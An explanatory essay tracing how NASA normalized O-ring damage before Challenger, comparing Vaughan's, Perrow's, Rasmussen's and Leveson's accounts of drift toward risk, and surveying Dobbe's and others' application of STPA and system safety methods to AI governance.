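# What system safety scholars draw from Challenger about gradual risk acceptance in AI

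## How did NASA come to accept the risk that destroyed Challenger?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people in an organization come to accept a departure from a standard as normal, usually because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the part that failed. Challenger is also a standard case in system safety, the engineering discipline that finds and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and institutions. Nancy Leveson, who works in that field, treats the same gradual move toward danger as a failure of control.

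### The joint and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah as steel segments, stacked one on top of another. In June 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster, where the seals meant to hold back the burning gas failed. Each joint had two rubber rings, called O-rings, behind a layer of insulating putty. The second ring was a backup for the first.

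Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 pressure test, the metal walls of the joint bent apart, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. This movement would loosen the squeeze on the rings just after ignition. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant trouble, and the basic design stayed the same.

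A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. Cold makes such a joint worse because cold rubber is slow to spring back. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the moving metal, while one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time the next morning. That evening, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida joined a teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. After that flight, a year before, engineers had found the worst gas leakage they had seen in the segment joints. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation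 but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, disputed the reasoning. Witnesses remembered him asking, "when do you want me to launch, next April?", and he told the Presidential Commission that he might have used some of those words.

Thiokol's team then asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launch. Nobody told the two senior NASA officials above Marshall in the launch chain about the argument.

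The air was 36°F at lift-off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Commission listed the joint temperature as 31°F, while a U.S. House of Representatives report (1986) gives Thiokol's later calculation of 16°F for the joint near the failure. By either figure, no previous shuttle had flown with a joint temperature within 20 degrees of Challenger's.

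### Misconduct or mistake

The Commission blamed managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer", and it devoted a chapter to launch schedule pressure. It also said NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk during the earlier years of flying with damaged O-rings "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette.

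Vaughan started from much the same view. She had been looking for an organization that broke its own rules, and the Commission's report seemed to offer her "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine. Then she read the underlying documents in the National Archives and concluded that the commissioners had not understood the working language of the people they questioned, and that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) therefore argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The book is a historical ethnography based on NASA's records, the Commission's interviews, the congressional inquiry and Vaughan's own interviews.

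Diane Vaughan responded to Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette in a chapter she largely wrote for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's engineers and managers thought at each launch that they had measured the danger and found it small.

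### How each acceptance became the next baseline

Vaughan found that the same five steps recurred throughout the joint's history. The first in-flight damage occurred in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. The full sequence is easier to follow in 1984, and nearly every step can be dated from the records collected by the Presidential Commission.

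1. A sign of danger appeared. The flight of 3 February 1984 came back with burned rings in two joints.
2. The organization acknowledged it officially. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a tracked record.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held 3,000 pounds per square inch.
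4. Managers formally accepted the risk. Marshall recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", and on 30 March the top-level review approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
5. The shuttle flew, on 6 April, and came home.

The margin in step three was five thousandths of an inch, but the standard behind it matters more. Although the design had allowed no gas to reach the O-rings, the working limit after March 1984 was 0.090 inches of damage.

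On the flight of 24 January 1985, at 53°F, soot blew past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and heat marked a second ring for the first time. Mulloy ordered a recap of every earlier incident. On 8 February Thiokol presented its most detailed analysis yet, which named low temperature as a factor for the first time, warned that the next flight might behave the same way, and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the top-level review on 21 February, the eighteen-page analysis had been cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had reclassified the joint in December 1982 as one without a dependable backup. It also cited the review of March 1984, so an acceptance of scorching on the first ring now served as precedent for accepting gas getting past it.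 The next shuttle flew on 12 April.

A flight later that month contradicted the model. When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint in June, it found that the first ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The second ring had also eroded, but it held. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves the problem or justifies going ahead, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The engineers said that the leak check before launch had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and that a higher pressure would fix this. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failed analysis at the nozzle had not cast doubt on the matching analysis for the joints between segments, he cited the leak check.

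At each of these reviews, people asked whether the new damage was within past experience, which included everything they had accepted before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this body of experience to "an elastic waistband".

### What 24 safe flights could show

On the eve of the launch Mulloy's case against a new temperature limit included the fact that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. A small calculation, offered here purely as an illustration, shows how little that record could prove. Suppose each flight carries the same chance *p* of disaster, independent of the others. The probability of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The one-sided 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so good a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

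(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At 95% confidence, a record of 24 flights without a loss is compatible with a risk of 11.7% per flight, or more than one loss in nine flights. A shuttle with a 5% chance of loss per flight would complete 24 flights safely about 29% of the time.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays constant. Drift is the gradual movement of an organization or system toward higher risk without any single decision to accept that risk, and this happened with the boosters. To make sure the rings sealed, engineers had raised the pressure of the leak check in stages, but the higher pressure blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with ring damage or leakage at the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. The early flights were therefore evidence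 only about joints checked at lower pressure. The flights were also not independent, since each safe return became a reason to tolerate more risk on the next. No earlier launch had tested the rings anywhere near 31°F.

The flight records contained better evidence of the risk than the number of safe returns. The Presidential Commission found O-ring damage on three of the twenty flights launched at 66°F or warmer and on all four launched at 63°F or colder. At the teleconference, managers compared only the flights with damage, which show no pattern with temperature on their own.

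### Vaughan's three causes

Why did nobody stop the sequence? Vaughan's answer has three parts, which she restates in a chapter of a history volume from NASA (2006).

Diane Vaughan starts with the work group, the engineers and managers who dealt with the booster joint from flight to flight, and how they came to share the belief that it was safe. Every shuttle mission had some anomalies, so they were considered ordinary. The signs of danger from the O-rings were also hard to read. Some were mixed, because a clean flight would follow a damaged one and the latest fix seemed to have worked. Others looked weak, such as the cold of January 1985, which people took to be a rare event in Florida. By late 1985 damage was so frequent that it had become routine, and the joint seemed to be behaving as predicted.

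That belief needed support from outside the group. Vaughan writes that the group's mutual affirmation was by itself "insufficient to explain the normalization of deviance", in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*. Her second cause is the culture of production. The White House and Congress had not given NASA enough money to keep its promises, and an agency that had prized technical judgment took on the habits of a business, with deadlines, efficiency targets and deference to rank. This production pressure seldom required anyone to choose schedule over safety. NASA halted flights for faults that everyone recognized as deadly, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But the schedule left no time for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following every procedure also reassured people that they had done all they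 could.

The third cause, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who could intervene, even if nobody tries to conceal it. Senior officials depended on the project group for their analysis, so they received the group's diagnosis, which got shorter at each level, as the eighteen pages did in February 1985. NASA had also cut its safety staff. Those who remained relied on NASA for money and authority while checking its work, and no safety representative heard about the teleconference.

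The records fit Vaughan's picture of rule-following less well here. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. Officials there knew nothing of this one, so Marshall broke a rule, whatever the motive.

### The same pattern in 2003

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam strikes, but they had occurred since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's mission. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, and managers refused. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the flight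 was unsafe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's acceptance of booster damage before Challenger and of foam strikes before Columbia had been identical in outline. This finding is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, since she worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter that makes the comparison. Still, the recurrence is hard to explain by blaming a few bad managers, because it came after 17 years and 87 missions, under different administrators, and after NASA had rewritten its review procedures. In her NASA chapter, Vaughan points out one marked difference, which is that the foam left no trail of worried memos like the one booster engineers had written before 1986.

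### Power and overruled dissent

Those memos are the strongest evidence for Vaughan's critics. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, argued in that book's 1999 edition that her account attributes to culture what should be attributed to power. In his view, managers used their authority over engineers to get the launch they wanted, and talk of shared beliefs obscures this.

Vaughan's account includes power. In her NASA chapter she faults the Presidential Commission for failing to mention "power that managers wielded over engineers", and she traces the culture of production to politicians who controlled the budget. She thinks this power works mostly through what people come to take for granted. The record of 1984 and early 1985 supports her, because Thiokol's engineers calculated the erosion limits themselves. Boisjoly testified that the rings' behavior in the first 170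 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly". Other testimony supports Perrow. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system although nobody had fixed it. He told the Commission that he did so because he "was asked to do it".

Participants make a related complaint from experience, since "mistake" can sound too mild to men whose warnings were overruled. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy that night, had asked that the launch temperature be an engineering decision. While his colleagues in Utah conferred off the line, he argued for delay, telling NASA managers he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside the booster's qualified range. Boisjoly felt that management was under heavy pressure to launch. Lund admitted that the usual burden of proof had been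 reversed and that he should have noticed.

Vaughan accepts nearly all of these facts, including the reversed burden of proof and the intimidated silence at the end of the call. But in her account, the pressure acted on managers who thought years of reviews had settled the safety of the joint, so they weighed only the consequences of delay. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that he had not taken the dispute higher because it broke no launch rule and had been resolved at his level. Boisjoly, though angry, said he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing an engineer. McDonald himself had signed the December 1985 letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem.

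Vaughan's explanation is strongest for the years up to the spring of 1985, when most of the people working on the joint believed they understood it. It is weaker for the last six months before the accident. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing of a catastrophe with "loss of human life". In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the boosters, opened a report with "HELP!", and by December he was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix. By then several of the engineers closest to the joint no longer believed they understood it. The shuttle kept flying because their managers, who had the authority to decide, still believed the joint was understood.

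## Why does Leveson expect systems to drift toward higher risk?

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk because the people in them keep adapting to pressure to cut costs and increase output. They notice each saving at once but usually don't notice the lost safety until an accident. She took the core of this argument from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen wanted to describe a pressure that acts on any workplace, whereas Vaughan had explained how one organization came to accept one damaged joint.

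### Rasmussen's boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke past the first, the workload becomes more than people will accept past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people try out variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push for lower cost and workers for less effort, and both pressures move work toward the safety boundary. If people cross it and cannot step back, an accident may follow.

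Backup defenses make this movement harder to notice. When several defenses cover the same danger, one can lapse with no visible effect. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on whether colleagues elsewhere have let their defenses lapse. Rasmussen concluded that defenses are "likely to degenerate systematically through time" when cost pressure dominates.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after its captain left the berth wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, schedules, berths and crew working patterns. People in separate departments made these decisions, each trying to be cost-effective, and none could see the combined effect. He thought that if someone had prevented the final mistake, a different one would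 very likely have caused the accident later.

This view made Rasmussen doubt common remedies. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they run, and people tend to use up any extra margin designers give them. He preferred to show people where the boundary lies and let them practice working near it.

Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such cases cannot show how often organizations under the same pressure stay safe. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the behavior he described, but it used a simulation built from his theory. The result shows that his argument is coherent but does not show how common drift is.

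### Safety as a control problem

Leveson turned Rasmussen's argument into an engineering method. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints, not only from failed parts. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench but can't tell whether it is safe without considering the plant around it.

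A hazard is a system state that, combined with worst-case surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. A safety constraint is a limit on behavior that keeps the system out of such a state. For the shuttle's boosters, the hazard was hot gas escaping through a joint, and the constraint was that the joint had to contain that gas. The safety control structure is the layers of people, organizations and machines responsible for enforcing the constraints, and the feedback between them. In a regulated industry, it can include everything from the legislature to a sensor on a pipe.

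Anyone or anything that controls a process has to meet four conditions:

- **Goal:** the controller has something to maintain, which in STAMP means the safety constraints.
- **Action:** the controller can affect the process.
- **Observation:** the controller can find out what state the process is in.
- **Model:** the controller has a process model, meaning what it believes, whether human or machine, about the state of the thing it controls.

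A thermostat needs a very small process model, containing little more than the current temperature and the desired one. A refinery manager needs a picture of how well staff maintain the safety equipment and follow the rules. Many accidents happen after the process model has stopped matching reality, because the controller then acts on the wrong picture. Leveson sorts the resulting unsafe control actions into four kinds:

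1. The controller does not provide an action that safety requires, or nobody carries it out.
2. The controller provides an action that is unsafe.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops a necessary action too soon or continues an action too long.

Analysts use this list in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for accidents before they happen. They identify the hazards, write a constraint for each one and draw the control structure. Then they ask, for every control action, how each of the four kinds of error could produce a hazard. Next they search the control loop for possible causes, such as missing feedback or conflicting orders from two controllers, and design protection against them.

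Leveson illustrates the method with a door over a high-voltage power source. The constraint is that the power must be off whenever the door is not closed. Writing "whenever the door is open" would be a mistake because it omits the case where the controller does not know the door's position.

The last part of STPA deals with drift. If the designers add a warning light to the door, workers may find a way around it because it slows them down, or someone may block it from view. The analysts therefore write down their assumptions about the light and its users, and the people running the system audit those assumptions. The analysts also repeat the analysis before any planned change and after any incident. NASA had eliminated the repeat analysis after incidents before it lost Columbia. Its engineers had identified foam damage as a hazard during the shuttle's design, but by 2003 the rules required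 a new hazard analysis only for a new or changed design, so foam strikes in flight did not trigger one.

### The booster joint as a control loop

Leveson's book briefly treats Challenger as a failure of control, and the Presidential Commission's evidence provides the details of the control loop. NASA's top-level flight review had the authority to approve a launch. Below it were the shuttle program's managers, then Marshall, then Thiokol, and finally the booster joint itself. Each level relied on the one below for information about the joint.

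The main feedback came from taking the boosters apart after each flight, which gave direct measurements, but late. Thiokol did not open the worst nozzle joint of April 1985 until June. Inspectors could also measure how much rubber was missing without learning how close the joint had come to failing. Leveson adds that NASA had introduced a new putty and new leak checks without adequately verifying that the joint still met its safety constraints. She also notes that Marshall's database never recorded that the second O-ring was not a dependable backup, although NASA had known this long before the accident.

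The process model at Thiokol and Marshall included the calculated limit on erosion. The June inspection found nearly twice that much, which showed that the model was wrong about that joint, but the engineers kept using it for the other joints. Officials further up knew even less about the joints' condition because they saw only a summary of Thiokol's analysis.

The missing control action was to ground the shuttle until engineers had fixed the joint, or at least to set a minimum launch temperature. NASA and Thiokol twice came close to taking it. In STPA's terms, Mulloy and Lund each stopped a necessary action too soon, Mulloy when he waived his launch constraint and Lund when he reversed his recommendation.

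The four conditions also help answer the question that divides Vaughan and Perrow. By January 1986, no one in the loop met both the model condition and the action condition, because the people with the better model of the joint did not have the power to stop the launch.

### Simulating NASA's new safety authority

The Columbia board recommended that NASA create a technical authority independent of the shuttle program. NASA then set up the Independent Technical Authority (ITA) under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions about standards and waivers to senior specialists called warrant holders. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents" working inside the projects. NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included Leveson to help assess the new structure.

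The group used STPA to examine how the ITA itself might fail. It found that engineers had no defined way to complain about a warrant holder, and that nobody was responsible for making sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. It identified about 250 risks, while NASA's own experts, working separately with a conventional method, had listed about 100. Leveson reports that the group's list included everything on NASA's, but concedes that her group had considered more organizations, such as Congress and the White House, and that NASA's experts may have considered some of the extra risks and discarded them. The comparison also did not check which risks later materialized, so it does not show that the longer list was better.

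Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, studied drift over time by building computer models of quantities that affect one another through feedback. They began with a small model of the shuttle program before Columbia. In one loop, meeting the launch targets raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. In another, fixing problems made people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. Accidents took years to happen, and until then the cuts to safety work looked harmless. Risk in this model rose and fell in cycles, rising slowly while the program seemed to be doing well. They concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a program appears highly successful.

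The full model had nine linked parts, including launch rate, the aging of the shuttles, safety staffing, learning from incidents and the ITA. The group ran it 200 times, each time varying the ITA's settings at random by up to 30% in either direction. The results fell into two broad patterns:

- In more than 75% of the runs, the ITA kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness still declined slowly, because success made safety look like a solved problem. In the sample run that the group describes, a serious incident or accident occurred around month 850, some 71 years in, when the equipment had aged.
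- In the unsuccessful runs, the ITA gained credibility and then quickly lost it. Accidents became frequent and NASA put more resources into safety, but by then the warrant holders had too little standing to make much difference. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

The 75% figure describes the model and the range of settings its builders chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chances. The builders drew on interviews, earlier accident reports and Leveson's long experience with the agency, and they put into the model the pressures they believed had caused drift. Drift in the model's output is therefore weak evidence that the theory is right.

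The simulations were more useful for comparing warning signs. Waivers of safety requirements, often considered a sign of trouble, accumulated only after risk was rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation rose earlier. At first investigators could keep up by working faster, but as cases built up they cut corners, which led to weaker fixes and a growing backlog. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising early signs was whether the Independent Technical Authority (ITA) could still recruit the best engineers, which NASA could track through job applications and staff turnover.

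### What Leveson adds to Vaughan

Leveson and Vaughan both reject the idea that a few bad managers explain the shuttle losses. Vaughan better explains why years of accurate feedback reassured the engineers instead of alarming them. Leveson's STAMP model shows where the process model of the joint differed from the joint's actual behavior, but it has no comparable account of how a group comes to share a belief.

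Leveson is more specific about what should have interrupted that process. Her list of NASA's problems before Challenger includes poor problem reporting, a lack of trend analysis and a "silent" safety program. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that the strong system safety program NASA established after the Apollo fire had kept its name, but most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors.

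Following Rasmussen, Leveson argues that systems drift toward higher risk because the daily pressures of work constantly weaken a good safety culture, so the struggle to maintain one never ends. She therefore finds it insufficient to blame an accident on culture and then call for a better one. Improving the culture requires changing the conditions that shape behavior. Dulac and colleagues go further and start from the hypothesis that engineers can model, analyze and design a safety culture.

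The two approaches lead to different priorities. Leveson would begin by giving someone responsibility for each constraint, along with the authority and information to enforce it. Vaughan's account directs more attention to the politicians who gave NASA more commitments than it had money to meet. These remedies are compatible, and Leveson's own diagrams include Congress. But some of what Vaughan and Perrow describe is hard to represent in a control diagram. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of STAMP, notes that STAMP's engineering formalism can fit awkwardly with interpretive accounts of culture and power. For example, a diagram can show that Mason outranked Lund, but not why one remark about hats carried so much weight.

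### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Warnings are easy to pick out after an accident, but Vaughan showed that the same signs looked mixed, weak or routine to the engineers at the time. Rasmussen also thought that individual decision makers could rarely see the whole situation. If both are right, calling drift "predictable" may mean little more than that accidents can be traced back to earlier events.

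Leveson proposes watching for drift with leading indicators, which are signs before an accident that risk is rising or that a safety assumption no longer holds. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2015) criticizes earlier work for seeking general measures, such as maintenance backlog, to suit a whole industry, and proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind a particular system's safety. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) list four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop indicators, and plan how to respond. People using this method only have to check whether the assumptions they wrote down earlier are still true, rather than recognize drift while they are in the middle of it.

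For the booster joint, for example, engineers could have written down each of the following assumptions before evidence contradicted it.

| Assumption | Evidence against it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure closes the joint | The metal walls bent apart in a test | 1977 |
| Hot gas does not reach the O-rings | A ring came back eroded from the second mission | November 1981 |
| The second ring is a dependable backup | NASA reclassified the joint | December 1982 |
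| Erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches | A nozzle ring had lost 0.171 inches | June 1985 |

The warning signs were all available before the accident, but these four assumptions were selected with hindsight. The shuttle depended on many others, and some of those must also have failed on flights that landed safely. Without knowing how often that happened, nobody can say how many false alarms the method would have raised or whether managers would have learned to ignore them.

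NASA also noticed every one of these violations, and it usually responded by replacing the broken assumption with a looser one. An indicator is therefore of little use unless people have agreed beforehand on a response that they cannot easily set aside. Mulloy's launch constraint was supposed to work that way, but he was able to waive it himself. An independent authority might have enforced the constraint, though in simulations by Dulac and colleagues even a successful one gradually became complacent.

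There is still little evidence that leading indicators can catch drift in time. In the highlights of her 2015 paper, Leveson writes that earlier indicators had "only limited success" and that hers "may be more successful". Dulac and colleagues tested their indicators only in simulation and wrote that evaluating them on the real system would take more work. Leveson cites SUBSAFE, the U.S. Navy's submarine safety program, as an example of prevention that works. It uses separation of powers, certification and regular audits. Its record is encouraging, but one successful program is not enough to tell how much of that record is due to those controls.

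Leveson's broader claim is hard to test because it describes a tendency, which is compatible with either outcome. Drift can be explained by inadequate controls, and continued safety by effective ones. A fair test would require researchers to choose the indicators in advance, follow many organizations, and count both the accidents the indicators failed to predict and the false alarms.

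## What do Dobbe and other safety scholars ask of AI governance?

Roel Dobbe, a control engineer by training who works at Delft University of Technology, wants companies and regulators to apply Leveson's methods to AI. He thinks they have to keep the whole system of software, users, managers and rules safe, because people can be harmed even when the model works as designed. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and draws an implication for AI from each.

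| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe asks for in AI |
|---|---|
| 1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system |
| 2. A chain of events cannot fully explain an accident | Set constraints on people and organizations as well as software |
| 3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | State what the controller must achieve, do, observe and know |
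| 4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Align what designers, operators and affected people believe about the system |
| 5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis |
| 6. Systems migrate toward higher risk | Set up audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organization that is open to learning |

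Dobbe does not discuss Challenger in the chapter, and he does not cite Vaughan. His idea of drift comes from Rasmussen and Leveson, and his main cases are more recent:

- **Tesla, 2016.** A car on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and its driver died. Tesla stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's design allowed long periods of disengagement.
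- **Uber, 2018.** A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Most reporters focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. The NTSB also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of drivers.
- **Boeing 737 MAX.** Two aircraft crashed after Boeing, under competitive pressure, had bypassed certain checks on how new engines would affect the autopilot.
- **Dutch welfare algorithms.** The government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system.

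Dobbe analyzes the Dutch case with Leveson's four conditions for control. Officials acted on illegitimate inputs, so the observation condition failed. Nothing in the system represented what a false accusation would do to a household, so the model condition failed, and no safety constraint ruled such accusations out. Dobbe argues that if the designers had accounted for the effect of their errors on families, they would have seen the need for safeguards such as a proper way to contest a decision.

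These cases are good evidence that accidents with automated systems involve organizations as well as software, but much weaker evidence of drift. Dobbe uses none of them to illustrate the sixth lesson, which he supports with Rasmussen's research on older industries.

### Drift and blame

Dobbe adopts Leveson's view that drift is predictable. He adds that users sometimes depart from a designer's procedures for good reasons, such as first-hand knowledge the designer lacked. Someone therefore has to be responsible for watching how the system actually runs, and Dobbe describes three ways to get the necessary feedback.

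Audits check whether people are enforcing the safety constraints and whether the reasoning behind the design holds up in practice. They can fail because staff behave differently when they expect an auditor, or because the auditor isn't independent. Dobbe favors Leveson's participatory audits, which are not punitive and cover every level of the control structure, including the people affected by the system.

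Investigations of accidents, incidents and anomalies should change the design and who is responsible for what. Dobbe warns that investigators tend to settle on a single root cause. Reporting systems can catch problems earlier, but staff won't use them if the interface is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear someone will use the information against them.

An organization can also use such feedback to justify looser limits, as NASA did in its reviews before Challenger. Audits would therefore catch drift only if auditors compared current practice with the original constraint rather than with the last accepted exception. Dobbe's chapter doesn't specify which comparison auditors should make. It also proposes no leading indicators for AI, although the sixth lesson calls for them.

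Dobbe considers the seventh lesson the most crucial. He draws it from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot who uses the term "Just Culture" for an organization where people feel safe reporting problems and are still accountable for their work. Dekker recommends handling adverse events separately from performance reviews, with explicit judgments and a right of appeal. He also says that people who know the work should take part, and that managers alone should not choose who does.

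Dobbe argues that a Just Culture does not excuse individuals, because system safety has produced better ways to assign responsibility. But a Just Culture mainly helps people share information. The Thiokol engineers voiced their concerns before the Challenger launch but lacked the authority to stop it.

### Why Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, which surveys the risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them. Dobbe (2025) replied within days in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He welcomed a passage in the report on system safety but noted that the executive summary did not mention it.

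Dobbe's main complaint was that the experts had confused safety with the reliability of models. Their glossary defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which a tester can look for in a model alone. He gives two examples of systems that can have one property without the other. A facial recognition system may identify people very accurately for a government that persecutes them. A weather model may often be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

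Dobbe also applies what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit like the strength of materials in bridge building, so developers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. When something goes wrong, competition pushes them to patch the software rather than rethink the design. Leveson traced nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades to flawed requirements, meaning mistakes about what the software should do, rather than coding errors. Dobbe thinks generative AI is the extreme case because its developers can't explain its inner workings and are far removed from the hospitals or power companies where others will install it.

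Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that people can state safety requirements only for a system in its setting, and then work out from those requirements what the model has to do. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends a simpler model or a different solution.

The next edition of the Report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), met part of his criticism. Its glossary has separate entries for safety and reliability, and defines a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. A table of fourteen methods for analyzing and evaluating risk includes system safety analysis, with STPA as the example. However, the discussion after the table covers benchmarks, model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers search a model for weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)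 also gives system safety assessment its own heading, though system safety remains a small part of both documents.

### Trying STPA on AI systems

Dobbe has also helped to test whether Leveson's hazard analysis can handle AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems:

- a statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of likely sepsis in preterm infants
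- a system, under development in Canada, that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes and delivers them without human approval
- text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboarding

The team drew three control diagrams for each case, covering stages from data collection to everyday use. In the sepsis case, one hazard was a doctor misdiagnosing the infant, which could happen if the doctor doesn't understand why the alarm went off and orders the wrong test. In the text-to-image case, developers might set a safety filter badly because the analyst who writes the safety requirements had no time to review the training data before launch. Missing feedback between teams was a recurring problem across the cases, for example when one group trains a model on data another group collected earlier.

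Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA could be applied to AI with few changes. They used published lists of AI harms to widen the list of losses beyond death and injury to include privacy, creativity and reputation. Drawing a boundary around the model was harder, because developers choose the data and the architecture but do not directly control what the model learns. The team wrote a guideline called PHASE based on this experience, and four graduate students tried out a draft.

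The study shows that trained analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and get plausible results. It was not designed to test whether STPA finds more real hazards than other methods or whether using it prevents harm. The team acknowledges that the analysis takes time and expertise, and that a diagram of control and feedback misses much of how people work together. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks largely on its own.

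Later work focused more closely on the leading AI companies. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposed that developers of the most capable models use STPA. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The documents described someone with authority to expand a model's deployment but nobody with authority to scale it back, though a real company might have such a person without saying so publicly.

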